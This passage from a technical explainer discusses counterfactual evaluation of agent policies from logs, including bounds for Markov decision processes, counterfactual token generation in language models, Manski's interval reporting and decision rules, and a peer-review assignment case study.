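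They suggest using the model to find cases worth reviewing. In a test, they simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a new treatment policy on records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. The new policy was worse than the one that produced the records, but importance weighting and a learned model both rated it better. The counterfactual runs gave equally optimistic estimates because they relied on the same learned model. But they also identified the 10% of patients who had died but whom the model predicted would have lived under the new policy. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five counterfactual runs ended with the patient going home. A doctor with the full chart could have spotted the mistake.

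### Bounds for a sequence of decisions

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) considers every causal model that fits the known probabilities. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In these models, each possible value of u amounts to a complete table of what would happen after every action in every state. The download example has four such tables, one for each kind of draw. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 10⁴⁰, far too many to search.

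Lally and colleagues prove that a search is unnecessary. Let p be the probability of what the record shows, given the recorded state and action, and let q be the ordinary probability of the outcome we are asking about, given the alternative. Without further assumptions, the chance that this outcome would have happened lies between

(q − (1 − p)) / p, or 0 if that is negative

and

q / p, or 1 if that is larger.

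For the download, p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, so the interval is again 0.2 to 1. If the recorded event had been 90% likely, the interval would have been narrower, from 0.56 to 0.67. We learn little about the chance terms from an event that was almost certain to happen, so the answer stays close to q.

They narrow these intervals by assuming counterfactual monotonicity and, for the recorded outcome, stability. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual run, and that an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely there. The failed retry therefore can't raise the mirror's chance above 0.6, and the interval becomes 0.2 to 0.6. If we also applied stability to the cases in which the retry would have succeeded, only 0.2 would remain.

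Monotonicity also excludes some Gumbel-max answers. In one example, the recorded action leads to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the recorded outcome is state 1. The alternative action leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Seeing state 1 seems no reason to change those probabilities, but the Gumbel-max model changes them to 0.35 and 0.65. With both assumptions, the bounds give exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

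For a whole run, Lally and colleagues calculate an interval for the probability of every possible transition at every step, which gives an interval counterfactual decision process. They then work backwards from the last step, assuming the least favorable probabilities within the intervals, to find the policy with the best guaranteed result. The method uses the record even after the first divergence, because it assumes that the same u would have acted on whatever state the other policy had reached by then. For the repair agent, this requires the luck of the recorded third edit to be informative about an edit made after a test.

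They tested the method on two versions of a grid-crossing task, one less predictable than the other, and on three other simulated environments. The widths below are averages over individual transitions. The last two columns give the average guaranteed score of their policy and of the policy derived from the Gumbel-max model, each under the least favorable causal model.

| Environment | Interval width, no assumptions | Interval width, both assumptions | Guaranteed score, their policy | Guaranteed score, Gumbel-max policy |
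|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, predictable | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, unpredictable | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

Their policy was bound to do at least as well on this measure, because they chose it to maximize the guaranteed score. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows how much can depend on an assumption that nobody can test. But for one sepsis run that ended badly, their cautious policy did worse on average than the Gumbel-max policy across the causal models they sampled. Their formulas also made constructing the counterfactual process 4 to 251 times faster than with the Gumbel-max model.

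Averaged over many runs of the unpredictable GridWorld, the bounds contained the target policy's true average value, and the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. This agreement doesn't support the Gumbel-max model's answers for single runs, because every causal model that fits the probabilities gives the same average. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in training. It compares each run with what other actions would have achieved under the same chance events, which helps separate an action's effect from luck. Any causal model that fits the probabilities will work, because the policy updates will still be right on average.

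### When the probabilities are estimates

So far we have treated the success rates as exact. Suppose instead we estimated them from about 400 tries each of the retry and the mirror, so each rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The retry might fail only 45% of the time, and the mirror might work only 55% of the time. The formula's lower limit would then be (0.55 − 0.55)/0.45 = 0, and the interval would widen from 0.2–1 to 0–1. With 40,000 tries of each, the interval would be about 0.18–1.

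Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (October 2026) bound counterfactual probabilities for whole runs in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They put a confidence interval around each transition probability, then find the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all values in those intervals and all causal models that fit those values. If the confidence intervals have a 90% probability of all containing their true values, so do the counterfactual intervals.

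In the predictable GridWorld, the target policy's true average value is 333. The researchers calculated bounds for 100 recorded runs and averaged them:

| Runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data brings the bounds closer to 249 and 387, but the gap of 138 between them remains because the causal model is unknown. The true single-run answers must average about 333, so the worst cases for different runs can't all be true at once, but nobody can tell which runs are the exceptions.

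The method can also find the fewest actions that would have had to change to guarantee a better expected result. In one GridWorld run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have kept most counterfactual runs out of the fire, though none would have reached the goal. Changing two would have taken more than 60% of them to the goal. Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appeared to be enough, especially in the predictable GridWorld and the aircraft task.

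These results depend on data about the alternative actions. In the performance tests, the recorded policy chose at random half the time, and the researchers assumed they knew which transitions were possible. A deterministic log would leave many of the probabilities completely unknown. The repair agent's states include the whole conversation, so they would rarely recur often enough to estimate the rest.

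### Does a language model's own randomness count?

At temperatures above zero, a language model draws each token at random, so the policy adds chance events to the run. Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual should keep those draws fixed. Because the recorded agent is deterministic, the question arises here only if the target policy samples its actions.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) argue for keeping the random draws fixed. In their example, a model says that its favorite color is blue, then adds that blue is the color of the sea. If the answer is changed to purple and the rest is generated with fresh draws, the model might thank the user for asking. With the original draws, it says that purple is the color of lavender, which keeps the form of the first answer. They use a Gumbel-max sampler and save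 the state of the random-number generator at each token so they can reuse the draws after changing the text.

In a test on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, one token was changed in each answer to 2,000 prompts and the rest was regenerated. Reusing the original draws gave text closer to the original than fresh draws did. This was expected, because stability favors the tokens in the original text. The result shows that the method works as designed, but not that the model would have written these words in any deeper sense.

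In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) change the model instead of the text, which is closer to asking about another policy. They infer the likely random draws behind a finished sentence and feed them to an altered version of the model. In one experiment, they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then used 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The museum was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactual versions and still in Paris in 45.4%. Other details also changed, such as the museum's founding date. The researchers acknowledge that other causal models fit the same language model, and justify the Gumbel version partly by its long use in research on how people choose.

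Both methods attach each draw to a particular token at a particular position, so they can't directly compare a weaker model with a stronger one that has a different vocabulary. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the recorded token, just as the Gumbel-max model raised the mirror's chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.8.

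*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) argues that the random draws shouldn't be held fixed, because a language model is defined by its output probabilities and the way a computer samples from them is an implementation detail. Some samplers take their random numbers from the clock. If we held those numbers fixed, what the model would have answered to another prompt could depend on when it was run. Beckers proposes running the model again with the new prompt and treating the output as one thing it might have written.

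Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 uniformly at random, whichever of two prompts it receives. It receives the first prompt and picks 1. Under stability, it would certainly have picked 1 after the second prompt too. According to Beckers, it might have picked any of the numbers, with equal probability. This is the old dispute between Morgenbesser and Slote, and Beckers sides with Slote.

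Beckers accepts that a preference for similar outputs can be useful, for instance to compare models with fewer samples. But it makes it harder to find a small change to a prompt that would have produced a very different answer. Beckers also shows how to impose stability directly, without the Gumbel-max model's additional effects.

The same reasoning could apply to genuinely random environments. For the download, it gives the independent answer of 0.6, because the agent never tried the mirror and so there was no result to preserve. But it would fit poorly if an outage was already under way when the agent chose, since the outage would have affected either choice. The right answer depends on how the failures came about, which we might learn from the servers' logs but not from success rates. Beckers leaves the general rule for such environments to future work.

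### A calibrated set of answers

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) covers a case with both kinds of randomness. An operator asks a language model to configure a mobile network, the network runs, and the model writes a report on the network's speed and delays. The operator then wants to know what report a different request would have produced. The method reuses the model's saved random draws and infers the mobile network's chance events from the recorded measurements with a neural network. It then replays those events in a simplified simulator with the new configuration.

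In 100 test cases, another language model compared the results with the true counterfactual report. It rated the counterfactual method's report closest in 92 cases and the report from a fresh run of the actual system closest in the other 8. Fresh runs don't repeat the chance events of the original run. The average error in speed was 0.15 for the counterfactual method and 0.28 for fresh runs.

Because the inferred chance events are uncertain, the method can repeat the process and return a set of reports. It drops reports that are poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops once it has one that scores high enough. Farzaneh and colleagues set the thresholds using 150 cases with known answers. This guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the set will include an acceptable report in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The guarantee is an average over similar cases, so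 the set for any particular run may not include the truth.

The true counterfactual reports were available only because the "actual" network was a detailed emulator, which the researchers could rerun with the same random seed. A live network can't be rerun this way, so there would be no such reports to calibrate against. If an environment does allow such reruns, forking the run with the same random numbers directly shows what would have happened.

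## Should a report give an interval or a single number?

Farzaneh and colleagues could calibrate their sets of reports because they had 150 cases with known answers. An evaluator with a deterministic log has no known answers for the runs where the policies diverge. The evaluator can report the full range of possible averages, which is 0.42 to 0.72 for the 100 bugs, or one value from that range, such as 0.60.

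### More data can make a wrong estimate look precise

The 0.60 estimate assumes that the target policy succeeds as often on the 30 diverging tasks as on the other 70. The usual 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 0.49 to 0.71. With 10,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.59 to 0.61. But the target's true average could still be 0.42 or 0.72, because the larger dataset would still lack the outcomes of the target's own actions on the diverging tasks.

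Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, describes research as combining assumptions with data to reach conclusions. With the same data, only stronger assumptions can give stronger conclusions. But stronger assumptions also make the conclusions less believable, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

Some assumptions are also nonrefutable, meaning that they fit the data as well as other assumptions that contradict them. A researcher can keep such an assumption forever and challenge critics to disprove it. The assumptions that gave averages of 0.42, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.72 all fit the log perfectly, so two evaluators could publish contradictory numbers from the same runs, which Manski calls "dueling certitudes".

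Manski's broader criticism is of "incredible certitude", or exact predictions that the evidence can't support. In March 2010, for example, the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws, predicted that a health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, without giving a range. For the decade after that it gave only a broad range, and its director explained that changes in health, insurance and medical practice were hard to predict. Manski points out that such changes could start soon after the law passed, so it made little sense to express uncertainty only from the eleventh year.

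Another way to get a precise answer is to estimate a different quantity. *DOLCE* describes methods that replace the target policy with one that the log can support. Some of them multiply the logging policy's odds of taking each action, which leaves a deterministic policy unchanged. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) criticizes economists for similarly estimating quantities because they can do so credibly, even if those quantities aren't the ones that matter for the decision.

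### Can anyone act on a wide interval?

If two agents diverge early on almost every task, the interval will cover nearly the whole scale, whatever the log contains. Readers who see several such intervals may start ignoring them. Even the range from 0.42 to 0.72 doesn't show whether to replace an agent that scores 0.50.

We can still make a decision when we know the possible results but not their probabilities. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, describes two rules for doing so. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best available choice, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

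| Choice | Score if the target's average is 0.42 | Score if it is 0.72 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the logging policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Switch to the target | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Send 73% of bugs to the target | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

If the only options are to keep the logging policy or switch, maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices. Maximin favors keeping it, because switching could lower the result from 0.50 to 0.42. Minimax regret favors switching, because that risks a loss of at most 0.08, while keeping the logging policy could miss a gain of up to 0.22.

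Neither rule makes up for missing evidence about the target. The logging policy's average always lies within the target's no-assumption interval, so an evaluator using maximin never has a reason to switch. Under minimax regret, the evaluator switches whenever the middle of the interval is above the logging policy's average. With scores from 0 to 1, this happens if the logging policy averages less than 0.5 on the diverging tasks. Here it fixed only 8 of 30, so the evaluator would switch to any target that diverged on the same tasks, even a very weak one. An evaluator who has evidence that the target is competent needs to use it to narrow the interval before applying the rule.

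The option in the last row of the table is possible when the decision covers many future bugs. Manski shows that splitting the bugs at random then minimizes the maximum regret. The target's share is the largest possible gain divided by the sum of the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss, which is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.08), or 73%. The split also produces new runs by the target, so the evaluator can update the interval and the shares after each batch.

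A wide interval can also show that more data is worth collecting. Someone who treats 0.60 as the answer has no reason to fork any of the 30 diverging runs. If the interval covers nearly the whole scale, the report can state that the log isn't enough to answer the question and that someone needs to run the target policy.

### What if the client wants one number?

In a story that Manski thinks may be apocryphal, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

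Sometimes a single number is necessary. Leaderboards need scores that can be ranked, and the US government needs one population figure for each state to allocate seats in Congress. Manski accepts that accounting systems need agreed figures, but argues that the people who produce them should still explain how uncertain the figures are.

He finds less support for the idea that people can't cope with ranges. The anxiety disorder associated with an intolerance of uncertainty affects only about 3% to 7% of people at some point in their lives. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, reports mixed evidence on whether communicating uncertainty reduces public confidence. It also explains that agreeing in advance on how much certainty a decision requires makes it possible to give an unqualified answer. For example, if a company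 will replace its agent only when the new one is sure to score at least 0.50, the answer for the interval from 0.42 to 0.72 is "no".

A single number can also be enough for a particular decision. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 45% chance that the target scores 0.60 and has no view about the other 55%. Even if the target scored 0.42 in all other cases, its expected score would be 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.42, or just over 0.50, so the manager can switch without analyzing those cases. Manski gives a more general version of this argument, but it works only if the chosen number is probable enough. Other readers may be less confident in 0.60 or face a different decision, so they still need the interval.

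### Models and prior beliefs

A worst-case interval can include results that nobody expects. If similar agents usually fix half of such bugs, it may seem unreasonable to allow for the target fixing none of the 30. A model that has predicted well before could be more useful.

How much to trust a model's estimate depends on how the model has been tested. As with Liu and colleagues' simulator, accuracy on held-out parts of the log isn't enough. Forks are a better test. If a model has accurately predicted how the target performs in forks on a random sample of similar tasks, that is good evidence that its predictions for the remaining tasks are accurate too.

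Bayesian statisticians can also get a single number by weighting each possibility by how likely it seems, then averaging. If every success rate on the 30 diverging bugs is equally likely, the target's expected average is 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.57. Someone who expects the target to match the logging policy's 27% success rate on those bugs would get 0.50, while someone who expects 60% would get 0.60. This method is coherent, and the prior beliefs may come from good evidence about other tasks. But the log fits every success rate on the diverging bugs equally well, so recording more tasks wouldn't bring these estimates closer together.

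Averaging published estimates doesn't solve the problem either. Manski criticizes a review that combined 134 studies of weight-loss surgery and reported an average loss of 61.2% of excess weight, with a confidence interval of 58.1% to 64.4%. The studies covered different kinds of patients over different periods, so it is unclear whom the average describes. Similarly, the mean of 0.42, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.72 is 0.56, but nobody has reason to believe the assumption that would produce it.

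### An arbitrary scoring scale

The no-assumption interval depends on the scoring scale, which can be arbitrary. Suppose the developers score deleting a customer's data at −10. If the target could do that on any of the 30 diverging tasks, the target's interval becomes −2.58 to 0.72. Under minimax regret, the developers would now keep the logging policy, because switching could lower the average score by 3.08.

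Reporting 0.60 instead wouldn't remove this dependence, because that estimate assumes the target never deletes data on the diverging tasks. A better solution is to report the share of bugs fixed separately from the share of runs with data loss. The 30 diverging tasks can't change either share by more than 0.30. The evaluator can also rule out data loss by running the agent without access to customer data.

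### Adding sampling error

The interval from 0.42 to 0.72 applies to the 100 recorded bugs. If they are a random sample and the evaluator wants the target's average over all such bugs, both ends have sampling error. Their standard errors are

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100) = 0.049 for the lower end

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 0.045 for the upper end

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show that a smaller margin is enough when the identification interval is wide. If the true average is 0.42, the reported interval might start too high, but it is very unlikely to end too low, because the upper end is about six standard errors away. The full 5% chance of error can therefore go on one side. The same reasoning applies at the other end,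 so the multiplier is 1.645:

0.42 − 1.645 × 0.049 = 0.34

0.72 + 1.645 × 0.045 = 0.79

The interval from 0.34 to 0.79 will contain the target's true average about 95% of the time, or more often if that average is well inside the identification interval. To cover the entire identification interval with 95% probability, the evaluator would use 1.96 and get 0.32 to 0.81. With 10,000 bugs, the interval for the true average would shrink only to 0.41 to 0.73.

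If few tasks diverge, the two ends are close together and errors on both sides matter. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiplier C so that

Φ(C + width / SE) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, "width" is the estimated distance between the two ends, and SE is the larger standard error. For the 100 bugs, C is 1.645. C would be about 1.80 if only two bugs diverged and 1.96 if none did.

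Stoye (2007) points out in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that the general version of this result requires an unusually precise estimate of the width. The share of diverging tasks meets this requirement because its estimate becomes very precise as the share approaches zero. Intervals that use other assumptions may not meet it.

An interval for the difference between the policies' scores is better for choosing between them. On the recorded bugs, the target policy scores between 0.08 lower and 0.22 higher. Some of the sampling error cancels because both policies face the same bugs, and the 95% interval for the difference is −0.12 to 0.29.

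### Intervals for peer review

Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues used this approach in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) to study how computer science conferences match papers with reviewers. Two venues had matched them partly at random, so that dishonest reviewers couldn't count on getting their friends' papers. No reviewer had more than about a 50% chance of getting any particular paper. The researchers wanted to know whether other matching rules would have assigned reviewers with more expertise, as rated by the reviewers themselves.

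The random matches allowed reweighting, but the alternative rules would also have chosen some pairs that had no chance under the original rule. For these pairs, the researchers compared several assumptions:

- The rating could be anywhere on the scale, as in Manski's worst-case bounds.
- A better match on every measure, such as text similarity and the reviewer's stated interest, never means less expertise.
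- Similar matches have similar expertise, which is the smoothness assumption that Khan and colleagues use.
- One of six fitted models predicts the rating correctly.

They checked the middle two on recorded pairs. When one match was better than another on every measure, its reviewer's expertise was at least as high in 80% of cases at one venue and 76% at the other. For smoothness, they chose limits that fewer than 10%, 5% or 1% of recorded comparisons violated. These checks are informative only if the unrecorded pairs follow the same patterns.

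The smaller venue was a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers. Its original rule gave equal weight to text similarity and the reviewers' preferences. Raising the weight on text similarity to between 0.75 and 0.9 significantly improved average expertise, even under the worst-case bounds. Above 0.9, the new rule chose so many unsupported pairs that the intervals were wide even with the stronger assumptions. The six models also gave different estimates there, although all had predicted held-out ratings better than a simple average did.

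The larger venue was a conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. Its worst-case intervals were too wide to compare the rules. The original rule gave text similarity a weight of 0.75 and subject overlap the rest. Under the assumption that better matches never mean less expertise, a text weight of 0.25 or less was clearly worse than the original. The smoothness assumption gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It remained unclear whether a much higher text weight would help.

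The researchers also compared the best and worst matching rules, as judged by the venues' own similarity scores, using only pairs that could have occurred under the original rule. Overlap therefore held, but some reviews were missing. These are the 95% intervals for average expertise, on a scale of 1 to 4 at the workshop and 0 to 5 at the conference:

| Venue and rule | Worst case | Better matches never worse | Similar matches alike |
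|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, best | 2.612–2.705 | 2.655–2.678 | 2.650–2.674 |
| Workshop, worst | 2.552–2.613 | 2.552–2.599 | 2.552–2.594 |
| Conference, best | 3.392–3.521 | 3.476–3.478 | 3.476–3.481 |
| Conference, worst | 3.259–3.385 | 3.339–3.342 | 3.340–3.344 |

At the conference, the best rule is ahead under every assumption. At the workshop, the intervals barely overlap under the worst-case assumption and don't overlap under either of the others.

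Even the worst-case intervals rely on some assumptions. For example, the researchers assigned reviewers who submitted nothing the average rating of the others. They also had much more randomness than a deterministic log provides. Saveski and colleagues note that when a logging policy is only slightly random, evaluators need further assumptions to assess policies that aren't similar to it.

### A model statement of results

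For the 100 bugs, an evaluator could write:

> The target policy diverges from the logging policy on 30 of the 100 recorded bugs, and the log contains no results for the target on those 30. On the other 70, both policies take the same actions and fix 42. With no added assumptions, the target's average score on the 100 bugs is therefore between 0.42 and 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the logging policy. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% interval for the target's average over all similar bugs is 0.34 to 0.79. If the target is at least as good as the logging policy on average, its score on the 100 bugs is between 0.50 and 0.72. The target's better benchmark results support this assumption, but they come from other tasks. If the target also fixes no more than 60% of the diverging bugs, which is its success rate on the other 70, its score is between 0.50 and 0.60. The logging policy fixed only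 27% of the diverging bugs, which fits this assumption but does not establish it. A model that assumes a 60% success rate on all the bugs predicts an average of 0.60, but the log has no data for testing that prediction on the diverging bugs. These figures are averages, and the log does not show whether the target would have fixed any particular diverging bug.
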